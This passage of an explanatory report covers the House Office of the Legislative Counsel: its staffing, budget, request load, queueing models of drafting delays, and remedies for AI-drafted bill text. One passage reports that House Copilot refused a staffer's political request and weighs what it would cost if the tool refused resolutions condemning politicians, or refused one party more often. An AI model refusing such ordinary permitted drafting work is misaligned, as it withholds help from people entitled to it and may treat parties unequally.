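| Less than ten years' service | 19 (40%) | 41 (56%) | 45 (58%) |
| Ten years or more | 28 | 32 | 33 |

The number of experienced attorneys at HOLC has grown since 2018, but the number of inexperienced attorneys for them to help has more than doubled. Over the same period, the number of attorneys with at least 30 years of service fell from about nine to about seven.

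Burke calls the result a "training bottleneck" because the attorneys who know an area of law best must teach it to new colleagues while they continue to draft. According to Ballou, rushing the two-year apprenticeship risks producing "undertrained and overwhelmed attorneys" who then leave. The four attorneys HOLC lost in 2023 took 52 years of combined drafting experience with them.

HOLC planned to hire 11 attorneys in fiscal 2025, up from its usual four to six. Four of the 11 had worked there before, so they could draft immediately and train others. The other seven, plus six more recruits planned for fiscal 2026, make 13 apprentices. Each apprentice usually has two trainers, so the office would have 26 training assignments to fill. It has about 33 attorneys with ten years of experience, though some trainers may have less. If each assignment took a tenth of a trainer's time, a figure assumed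 here for illustration, HOLC would lose the work of 2.6 of its 78 attorneys.

That is a modest burden for the office as a whole, but it can be a heavy one for a single team, since an expert in pensions is of little help with a bill on fisheries. Suppose a team of four has two experts and too much work. When it gets a recruit, both experts spend part of the week training the new attorney, and for some months the team produces less than before. Burke's testimony describes this as the hardest case, since the teams that most need another attorney have the least time to train one.

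### What the House has paid for

HOLC's budget has grown with its staff. Ballou's testimony implies a budget of $14.7 million for fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2026, Burke asked for $18.4 million and Congress provided $18.74 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

HOLC requested $19.202 million for fiscal 2027, the year beginning in October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Legislative Branch* (2026) included the full amount both when a subcommittee took up the bill in April and when the full committee reported it in May. HOLC fared better than the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs and whose funding the same bill would cut by almost a quarter. As of July 30, the House had not voted on the bill.

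Still, the increase is only 2.5%, or $462,000. Ballou and Burke both put personnel at 93% of HOLC's spending. Spread across 78 attorneys and 23 support staff, that is about $173,000 per employee in fiscal 2026. The increase would therefore pay for fewer than three more people, and only if no current employee got a raise. The money will more likely go to raises. Both men told appropriators that the cost of housing and childcare in Washington was hurting morale.

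The House would raise the allowances that pay for members' offices by $50 million, to $900 million, and hold spending on committee staff flat. Members' offices generate a large part of HOLC's requests. Committee staff are often the people who can settle the policy before an attorney starts writing. TaxProf Blog cites research by the tax scholar George Yin showing that the number of committee staff fell after 1994, most sharply at the Ways and Means Committee. That decline leaves HOLC's attorneys with fewer experts to call when a draft makes no sense, but it is too old to explain why their work would have become harder since 2023.

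### Requests per attorney

Dividing requests by attorneys gives a rough measure of the load. In the first 13 months of the 118th Congress, HOLC received 21,979 requests. It had 61 attorneys in the first session and 68 in the second, so each attorney had between 323 and 360 requests. The figure is probably closer to 360, because 12 of the 13 months fell in the first session. In the current Congress, HOLC has had 23,239 requests and 78 attorneys, or 298 requests per attorney.

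The load per attorney therefore fell by 8% to 17%. HOLC was hiring during both periods, so the result depends on which headcounts are used. With the least favorable pairing, 68 attorneys for the earlier period and the April 2025 count of 73 for the later one, the load per attorney barely falls, from 323 to 318. It does not rise under any pairing of the published figures.

A load of 298 requests in 13 months is slightly more than one per working day. The average request must therefore take much less than the invented ferry bill's ten hours, and many are presumably small revisions or short amendments.

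An office can have fewer requests per attorney than before and still have too many. Burke was already describing backlogs in April 2025, and they may have begun years earlier. But if HOLC is under more strain than it was in 2023, the number of requests cannot be the reason. The requests must have become harder, the attorneys must have become slower, or supplied text must take longer to review.

Inexperience probably explains little of the change since 2023, because 51% of attorneys already had less than ten years' service then, compared with 58% now. If these attorneys complete 70% as many requests as their senior colleagues, adjusting for experience reduces the fall in load since the first session of the 118th Congress from 17% to 15%.

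Harder requests are a more likely explanation, and AI is not the only reason requests may be harder. *Loper Bright* was decided in June 2024, between the two periods, and changed how HOLC's attorneys advise clients. If every conversation about an agency's powers now takes longer, requests that raise those questions take more time even when no AI was involved.

### How much slower the work would have to get

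To cancel the fall from 323 requests to 298, the average request would have to take 8.5% longer. If a share *p* of requests take *m* times as long as before, and the rest take the same time, the two loads are equal when

> 1 − *p* + *p* × *m* = 323 ÷ 298 = 1.085

With a fifth of requests affected, *m* is about 1.4. Other shares give:

| Share of requests that take longer | Cancels the fall from 323 if each takes | Cancels the fall from 360 if each takes |
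|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times as long | 3.1 times as long |
| 20% | 1.4 times as long | 2.0 times as long |
| 50% | 1.2 times as long | 1.4 times as long |

In the ferry example, fixing a supplied draft with faults in half its provisions took 12 hours, or 1.2 times the ten hours needed to write the bill from scratch. At that rate, 42% of all requests would have to come with such a draft for AI-drafted text alone to cancel even the smaller gain. A padded draft with twice as many provisions as it needed took at least 1.3 times as long as writing from scratch, which lowers the share to 28%. Both shares would have to be higher if some of the AI drafts replaced drafts from lobbyists.

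Nobody outside HOLC knows what share of requests include AI-drafted text. A quarter is conceivable, given how routine staffers say AI has become. But many requests are for small amendments or changes to a draft that HOLC wrote, and clients have less reason to use a chatbot for those. On these numbers, AI text could plausibly use up part of the capacity HOLC gained by hiring, but it would use up all of it only if *Loper Bright*, training or something else also added to the workload.

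### How a small slowdown becomes a long wait

An 8% increase in work sounds tolerable. In an office with little slack, it can double the time that clients wait.

Imagine one attorney whose requests take a day each on average. If requests come in at 85% of the rate at which the attorney can finish them, the attorney is busy 85% of the time, a figure that queueing theorists call utilization. The attorney is free for the other 15%, but requests do not arrive evenly. Three may come in on Monday and none until Friday, and the time lost on an idle Thursday is no help with Monday's pile. In the simplest standard model, the average time from request to finished draft is

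> time to completion = working time per request ÷ (1 − utilization)

At 85%, that is 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 days, most of which the request spends waiting its turn. Now let each request take 8% longer, with the same number coming in. Working time rises to 1.08 days and utilization to 91.8%, so the average becomes 1.08 ÷ 0.082, or 13.2 days. The result depends heavily on how busy the attorney was to begin with:

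| Utilization at the start | Average time to completion | After an 8% rise in time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 days | 4.4 days |
| 85% | 6.7 days | 13.2 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 38.6 days |
| 95% | 20 days | no limit: the backlog keeps growing |

By the same arithmetic, hiring can shorten HOLC's waiting times. The difference between 323 and 298 requests per attorney is also about 8%, so an office that hired enough to move from 92% to 85% utilization would halve its waiting time. An 8% rise in time per request would then undo that gain.

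HOLC's actual utilization is unknown, and the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that working times vary widely, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the attorney takes requests in order, nobody withdraws one, and no colleague can help. The last assumption makes a large difference. If five attorneys share one queue and any of them can take any request, the average at 85% utilization is only 1.9 days, and the 8% slowdown raises it to 3.2 days. HOLC's teams fall somewhere between these cases, since colleagues can cover for each other within an area of law but not much beyond it.

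The least realistic assumption is that requests arrive at a steady rate, as the first two months of 2025 showed. Suppose HOLC can finish 1,900 requests a month, a figure invented for illustration. It would have had about 1,800 of the 5,623 requests from those 60 days left unfinished in early March. Over the next 11 months, HOLC received about 1,600 requests a month, so it could have cleared 300 old ones each month and finished the backlog around September. Aides could have waited weeks for a bill that summer because HOLC was overloaded, even though requests were running below the previous Congress's level.

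When a committee schedules a markup, HOLC moves that committee's bills ahead of other requests, so the extra delay falls on members who are waiting for a bill to introduce. The average wait could double without the committee chair noticing any change.

When a deadline rules out delay, extra work causes other problems. Amendments to the defense bill are useless after the Rules Committee's cutoff, so the attorneys finish them by working late or checking them less thoroughly. They can also drop work that has no deadline. Burke told appropriators that excessive workload already limits joint drafting sessions and teaching. If aides learn less, they have more reason to ask a chatbot, and HOLC may get more of the drafts that take the longest to fix.

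### No published turnaround times

The best evidence of overload would be the average time from request to finished draft in each of the past several years, but HOLC does not appear to publish it. Burke's 2025 testimony has a section headed "Reducing Backlogs and Turnaround Times" that contains no figures for either.

HOLC probably already has the data to measure how long it takes to complete requests. It recently upgraded its document management system, which now keeps a client's emails and drafts together, and Ballou had hoped in 2024 to use it for reports on workflow. The dates on the first email and the last draft would give a turnaround time for each request. This measure would be imperfect because it would include delays that HOLC didn't cause, such as a month spent waiting for a client to decide how a bill should treat Puerto Rico.

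Members' offices can't easily check the progress of their requests either. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026) reports that a study by HOLC and the House Clerk proposed a portal for tracking them. Until something like it exists, outsiders have to judge the backlog from HOLC's qualitative descriptions and its clients' complaints.

### "Multiply it by 100"

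Ari Hershowitz expects the problem of too much text to get much worse. He told Politico that it was "already at 10" and "now you multiply it by 100." TaxProf Blog similarly argues that AI produces text at alarming speed while the capacity of human experts stays relatively fixed.

HOLC has added 31 attorneys in about seven years, so its capacity has not been fixed over the long run. But the blog is right that capacity is fixed over a few months. A recruit takes two years to train, while a congressional office can start using a better chatbot the same day. If requests doubled, HOLC would need 156 attorneys to keep the load at 298 requests each. At its recent, unusually high rate of 11 hires a year, reaching that number would take seven years even if nobody left.

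The published figures so far show no such growth in requests. But they stop in early 2026, when many House staff had only just received Copilot, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. A hundredfold increase is still hard to imagine, because someone in a congressional office has to want each bill enough to send an email. That doesn't limit how long each request can be. An aide who once sent HOLC two paragraphs can now send forty pages, and HOLC would count either as one request.

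## What the House can do about it

The extra work created by a bad draft can fall on the HOLC attorney who receives it, the aide who sends it, or the attorney who picks up the bill a year later. If none of them does it, a court may have to. Some of the proposed remedies would reduce the total work, while others would only shift it to someone else.

### Formatting without legal review

By April 2025 HOLC had set up its first "formatting only" track. Clients who already have a text can ask HOLC to put it into the House's format without an attorney checking whether it does what they want. Burke told appropriators that this lets attorneys concentrate on clients who want legal review. It also helps the Clerk of the House and the Government Publishing Office (GPO) process text that HOLC did not write.

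The track does save time by letting errors through, including AI errors. That is sensible for most bills, because most never advance and their errors do no harm. Suppose formatting takes half an hour and fixing the ferry bill takes 12 hours, as it did when half its provisions were faulty. Suppose one formatted bill in 20 later advances, and an attorney then needs 24 hours to fix it because cosponsors and trade groups have grown attached to the wording. The average time is half an hour plus a twentieth of 24 hours, or 1.7 hours per bill. Nearly half of the formatted bills would have to advance before the track took more of HOLC's time than it saved.

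This works only if somebody does the later review. A bill that a committee takes up will normally get one, but a floor amendment has no markup of its own, and in 2024 the House agreed to 338 amendments to the annual defense bill. Burke described the track as open to clients with "proposed legislative text", which could include amendments. Limiting it to bills for introduction would still save much of the work and avoid the worst of the risk.

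A bill that has only been formatted also looks like one that an attorney has checked. A colleague deciding whether to cosponsor it cannot tell the difference, and an attorney who later takes it over can tell only if HOLC's files record whether the request was for formatting or legal review. The clients who most need legal review may also be the most likely to skip it, since a chatbot's text looks finished. Some of them would have had no review anyway, because a member can introduce a bill without going to HOLC.

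### Moving attorneys to the longest queue

Burke also proposed a "floater team" of two or three attorneys whom HOLC could reassign every week. In the testimony's example, floaters would help draft the health finance team's ordinary bills, which pile up while that team works on a committee markup.

The simple queueing model used earlier, in which each attorney has a separate queue and a request takes a day of work, suggests that this could help a great deal. Take a team of four that is busy 95% of the time:

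| Help for the team | How busy each attorney is | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 20 days |
| A floater who knows the subject | 76% | 4.2 days |
| A floater who works at half speed | 84% | 6.4 days |

Even a slow floater cuts the wait by two-thirds. But if the floater is taken permanently from a team of four that is 70% busy, the other three attorneys become 93% busy, and their clients wait 15 days instead of 3.3. The plan therefore needs extra attorneys, and Burke said HOLC would start the floater team only after it had filled every high-priority gap.

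It also needs attorneys who can work in several areas of law, and these are mostly the experienced ones HOLC already needs to train its recruits. Burke's example suggests that HOLC could limit this problem by giving floaters the simpler bills for introduction and leaving the markup to the specialists.

A floater team would shorten waits whatever had caused them, but it would not make any AI draft quicker to fix.

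### Software that applies the edits

The House already has software, the Comparative Print Suite, that tests a bill's amendatory instructions by showing how existing law would read if Congress passed the bill. HOLC maintains it with the Clerk, and the House released it to all its offices in October 2022, according to Ballou. ChatGPT came out the following month, so the suite was not a response to AI drafts, though coverage that describes the two together can give that impression.

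For the invented harbor bill, the software has to recognize "Section 4(b) of the Small Harbors Act of 1998" as a citation and find the section's current text. It then looks for the words the bill strikes, makes each change, and marks the deletions and additions. It does this with natural language processing, a branch of AI that deals with ordinary text. The Next Web describes the result as a view of changes to the U.S. Code. But where the Code is not positive law, the suite relies on HOLC's Statute Compilations, which Ballou called a key component.

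When the suite cannot place a change with confidence, it returns an error. "There's no hallucinations," Ari Hershowitz told Politico. According to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, Charlotte Lee, who worked on the suite, told a House hearing this year that it prompted users to verify changes it could not compute. The software makes routine edits and leaves doubtful ones to a person, which is a good arrangement for a tool that lawyers have to trust.

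Hershowitz is right that the suite does not make up law, but it will faithfully carry out a bad instruction. These are the errors from the earlier examples:

| Error in the draft | Likely result in the suite |
|---|---|
| The bill strikes "shall not pay", but the act has "may not pay" | An error, because the words are not there |
| The bill cites section 6 in place of section 5, and both contain "$500,000" | A clean edit to the wrong section, which a careful reader may notice |
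| The bill defines "State" as the 50 states, and the member wanted to include Puerto Rico | A clean insertion |
| The bill creates a deduction, and the member wanted a refundable credit | A clean insertion |

An aide with a chatbot's draft could run it through the suite before emailing HOLC, provided the software can read the file. This would shift some checking from the attorney to the aide, but it would also reduce the total work, because the aide can give the error message to the chatbot and ask for a corrected instruction, which may take a few minutes. An attorney who finds the same error has to work out what the aide meant. HOLC could also run the suite on every text in the formatting-only track, so that clients who decline legal review still learn when an instruction does not work.

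Trade associations and advocacy groups write some of the AI drafts, but the suite is a tool for House staff. In its *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026), Daniel Schuman's American Governance Institute asks appropriators to make the comparative print project available to the public. This would let a lobbyist test a draft without taking up HOLC attorneys' time, though someone would have to pay to run and support a public version.

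Another approach is to give chatbots the correct law from the start. In late 2025 GPO announced a server that lets AI systems query its official documents using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. GPO's website hosts the Statute Compilations, so if the server includes them, a chatbot could copy section 5 of the harbor act from the text that HOLC's attorneys use. The only change Congress would need to make is connecting the chatbot to the server.

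Congress.gov, an official source of bill text, has instead become harder for AI tools to read. On June 16, 2026, so many AI bots visited the site that it began to crash, First Branch Forecast reports. The Library of Congress then made visitors prove they were human, which cut traffic by 98% and kept the site running for people.

### What HOLC's own attorneys may use

Lee told Politico that HOLC's attorneys cannot use commercially available AI. Burke had written in March that HOLC had organized a staff group to evaluate Microsoft Copilot, as the House had authorized, in order to make work such as legal research more efficient. Copilot is a commercial product, so the two statements conflict if taken literally.

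They are consistent if Lee was talking about drafting. In 2025 the HOLC attorney Veena Srinivasa said that the office was not allowed to use AI tools in drafting, and nothing in Burke's account of the Copilot test suggests that this has changed. According to a House hearing transcript, Copilot licenses would be open to every House support office from January 2026. Most likely, some HOLC staff are allowed to test one commercial tool for research and similar work, but the office's attorneys are not allowed to use AI to write bills.

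Outsiders can't confirm this from a published rule. "There's no public list of the tools that are approved," Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told FedScoop, referring to both chambers.

Letting attorneys draft with AI could save more time than any change to the queue. If it halved the time they need to write and check, writing the ferry bill from scratch would take 6.5 hours instead of ten, and fixing a supplied draft would take six hours plus repairs instead of eight plus repairs. Starting again would then be quicker if at least two of the 20 provisions were faulty, or three if AI also halved the repair time. Attorneys could discard mediocre drafts without losing time, and would be working with text they had requested themselves.

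HOLC has good reasons to go slowly. It owes its clients confidentiality, so it needs to know where a tool sends their text. House officials chose Copilot partly because it keeps congressional work inside one system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But they also had it refuse political requests. One refusal that a staffer shared began, "I can't create content that criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians." Members ask for resolutions that condemn politicians, and HOLC, as an impartial office, has to draft them for both parties. It would be a nuisance if a tool refused to help with those resolutions, and a serious problem if it refused one party's requests more often than the other's.

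An attorney might also read less carefully after an AI review turns up no faults. HOLC could measure this with old requests whose faults its attorneys have already found. Half the testers would review a draft with Copilot and half without it, and HOLC would count the faults each group missed and the hours each took.

The House would also need a sensible standard for judging the results. Wilson, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, criticized the Library of Congress for treating AI as a matter of "100 percent accuracy or nothing". The case against requiring perfect accuracy is stronger for HOLC than for a service that publishes AI summaries, because an attorney would read everything the tool produced. A fair test would compare what an attorney working late the night before a markup produces with AI and without it.

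### Asking clients to say where a text came from

HOLC could ask clients to disclose when a chatbot wrote a draft. An attorney could then rewrite or discard a bad draft sooner, with less worry that trade groups had negotiated its wording. HOLC would also learn what share of its requests include AI-written text, a figure nobody has now. HOLC's duty of confidentiality should make disclosure less embarrassing, since the answer would go only to the client's lawyer.

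However, many aides could not say accurately whether a draft from outside was written with AI, and "AI-drafted" could mean anything from a comma corrected by AI to a whole bill written by it. Some clients would deny using AI because of the taboo, and an attorney who believed them might check the text less carefully than before.

A more useful question would be which words the client needs to keep and who has agreed to them. It applies equally to drafts from lobbyists and chatbots, and the attorney would learn from the answer what they are free to change. An aide would need two minutes to answer, and that could save an attorney an hour. It would still be a problem if an aide who had not read the draft said to keep all of it, but the attorney would have grounds to ask again.

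HOLC could put the question on a request form, or the House could require disclosure in the rules it adopts for the new Congress in January 2027. According to Wilson, the current rules package already directs the House to continue integrating AI. None of the officials in Politico's story appears to have proposed such a rule. Enforcement would probably be as weak as it is for the House's existing AI guidance.

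Individual offices can go further. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to produce final products, requires them to take AI training, and has unannounced spot checks. A House office with the same policy could also forbid aides to forward an AI-drafted bill without reading it. People who know what the member wants would then check the bill first. But enforcement would depend on managers noticing violations. A Republican press secretary told the Post that her own assistant had broken their office's policy.

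### Sending an outline in place of a bill

HOLC could also encourage clients to outline the policy in a page or two and leave the bill text to its attorneys. In the ferry example, if a good outline cut the time to settle the policy from three hours to two, the attorney could write the whole bill in nine hours, compared with the 12 it took to fix the draft with ten faulty provisions.

The outline would restore the order in which Ward Hussey wrote tax law, with the policy choices first. It would also be a better task for a chatbot than drafting the bill. An aide could ask a chatbot to list the decisions that a ferry grant program requires, take the list to the member, and send HOLC the answers. If the list omits Puerto Rico, the attorney will still ask about it, because there is no finished definition of "State" to obscure the omission.

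British government lawyers work roughly this way. A department sends the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel written instructions that explain the policy and the existing law, and the office's drafters write the clauses. But a department has its own lawyers and policy experts to write those instructions, whereas a House aide may cover half a dozen subjects alone, so writing a good outline would be real extra work for many offices.

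Outlines can also hide problems. Everyone in a meeting may agree to "help ferry commuters with a tax break" and then disagree when someone has to write down who qualifies. If a draft contains a negotiated compromise, a summary would leave out the part that took the most work. For such bills, HOLC would want both the text and the outline.

HOLC cannot require clients to send only outlines, because the 1970 act directs it to advise members on drafts that other people have prepared. It could still give clients a reason to send outlines. An office that got its bill a week sooner because it answered the attorney's questions in advance would probably answer them in advance again. A page limit would help, because a chatbot can inflate an outline to 15 pages as easily as it can inflate a bill.

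### Training

HOLC already teaches House staff. According to Ballou, more than 400 had completed its Leg Counsel 201 course in the 118th Congress by April 2024, and in 2025 Burke planned a Leg Counsel 301 on the later stages of drafting. HOLC also runs a joint course with the Congressional Research Service on turning policy ideas into legislation. Each of these courses could include an hour on what to check in an AI draft.

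The House buys AI tools faster than it teaches people to use them. It bought its Copilot licenses in summer 2025, but the training, which Microsoft delivers, began in February 2026. AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* explains that the chambers' IT offices approve tools but avoid telling staff exactly how to use them, so that each member can set the limits. Wilson reports hearing at every Capitol Hill training session that staff feel behind and unsure what is permitted.

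Teaching aides initially takes attorneys away from drafting. If an attorney spends eight hours preparing and teaching a class of 25 aides, and each aide later saves an attorney one hour on a single request, HOLC gains a net 17 hours. It gains more if the aides stay and send more requests, and less if they leave for other jobs within a year, as many do. HOLC also has the least time to teach when its workload is heaviest.

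Staff outside HOLC could teach the classes. Wilson proposed in testimony a new nonpartisan House office, the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH), with six staff to run training and office hours. That would save HOLC's attorneys time, but a class that only taught aides to get longer and more polished text out of Copilot could increase HOLC's work. Aides need to learn to recognize the decisions in a bill, and drafting attorneys know that subject best.

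### The fiscal 2027 requests

The House appropriators, who met HOLC's own budget request in full, were less generous with technology. The outcomes here come from the Congressional Research Service, and C-TECH, the experiment fund and the extra money for security reviews are Wilson's proposals:

| Proposal | Amount sought | House committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| HOLC's budget | $19.202 million | $19.202 million |
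| House Modernization Initiatives Account | $10 million | $4 million, the same as in 2026 |
| C-TECH | $1 million | No line for it |
| Experiments with AI at eight support agencies | $650,000, of which $50,000 for HOLC | No line for it |
| Faster security reviews of new technology | $500,000 | No separate line |

HOLC's $50,000 would have paid for one year of experiments comparing at least two AI platforms, led by drafters rather than technologists. That is a small sum, about what HOLC spends on one employee in three and a half months. It would not have covered the attorneys' time, which would have cost about another $50,000 if six of them had each spent 5% of the year on the tests. Still, Burke has described a test of only one product, Copilot, and HOLC would learn little from it about competing products.

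HOLC could pay for such a test from its own budget, but almost all of that budget goes to salaries. The modernization account matters more, because HOLC's larger software projects have depended on it. In March 2023 HOLC requested money from the account to study how its attorneys and clients could work on drafts together, and the House approved the request 11 months later. The study has since led to a proposal for an online portal, where HOLC could ask clients which words they need to keep. HOLC's main drafting software also needs to be replaced. It was 20 years old in 2024, when Ballou said it was at the end of its useful life.

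John Rackey of the Bipartisan Policy Center and Danielle Stewart of the POPVOX Foundation both asked appropriators for the full $10 million, according to AGI's *Legislative branch appropriations documents*. At $4 million, a portal for HOLC has to compete for funding with every other new project in the House.

Security approval for a new tool may take longer than getting the money for it. Wilson testified that approval often takes more than a year, that some applicants never get a formal answer, and that minor updates go through the same process as tools that handle sensitive data. An AI model that HOLC chose today could be well out of date by the time its attorneys were allowed to use it. Wilson's proposal to review low-risk tools faster would help, though software that processes confidential drafts should not count as low-risk.

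Appropriators can also use the bill's accompanying report, H. Rept. 119-666, to instruct House offices without giving them money. At the May markup, members added report language on matters such as childcare, software for answering constituents' mail and a quilting show. The Congressional Research Service lists no amendments concerning HOLC or AI drafting.

### Who answers for the text

Rep. Norma Torres, a Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, told Politico that responsibility rests with members and their staff and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". Rep. Joe Morelle, the committee's senior Democrat, told Politico that AI cannot replace HOLC's professionals. In June, Morelle had said that using AI to develop legislation quickly was not "good, necessarily, but that's the world we're living in", FedScoop reported.

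Few people would disagree with Torres's principle, but it does not settle who checks the draft. A member can accept full responsibility for a bill and still send HOLC forty unread pages. The principle would save attorneys time if members took it to require someone in their office to be able to explain every provision before HOLC sees the bill. Morelle's position is more directly relevant to funding because it supports keeping HOLC's attorneys even if AI makes each of them faster.

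Wade Ballou told Politico that AI can help lawmakers process information but cannot replace the art of drafting. TaxProf Blog takes a more hopeful view of AI as one tool in a conversation with expert drafters, and attributes the current trouble to making it the only step between an idea and a bill. In such a conversation, an aide could ask AI to draft the ferry benefit as a deduction and as a refundable credit, see both within a minute, and have an attorney explain which one would help the deckhand.

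Ballou and the blog both want a person who knows the law to draw the policy out of the client, but they differ on whether AI should write any of the text. Ballou's doubts about what AI can write may not last, given how fast the models are improving. The blog's proposal has a more practical problem, because it requires long sessions with attorneys, who Burke says already have too little time. Under the current restriction, the aide would also have to operate the chatbot.

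A California lawmaker wants to amend the state's constitution to prevent the use of AI tools to draft legislation, according to WCBE's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). California already has a safeguard that the House lacks. Its Legislative Counsel writes a digest for every bill explaining how it would change existing law, while the comparable House document usually comes only after a committee has approved the bill.

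A ban in the House would spare HOLC some bad drafts if people obeyed it. But it would be hard to enforce against an aide who retyped a chatbot's text, and harder still against a trade association. It would also rule out the sessions that TaxProf Blog describes. And without a careful definition of AI, it could take away the Comparative Print Suite from HOLC's attorneys, which Hershowitz describes as the first AI tool in the House.
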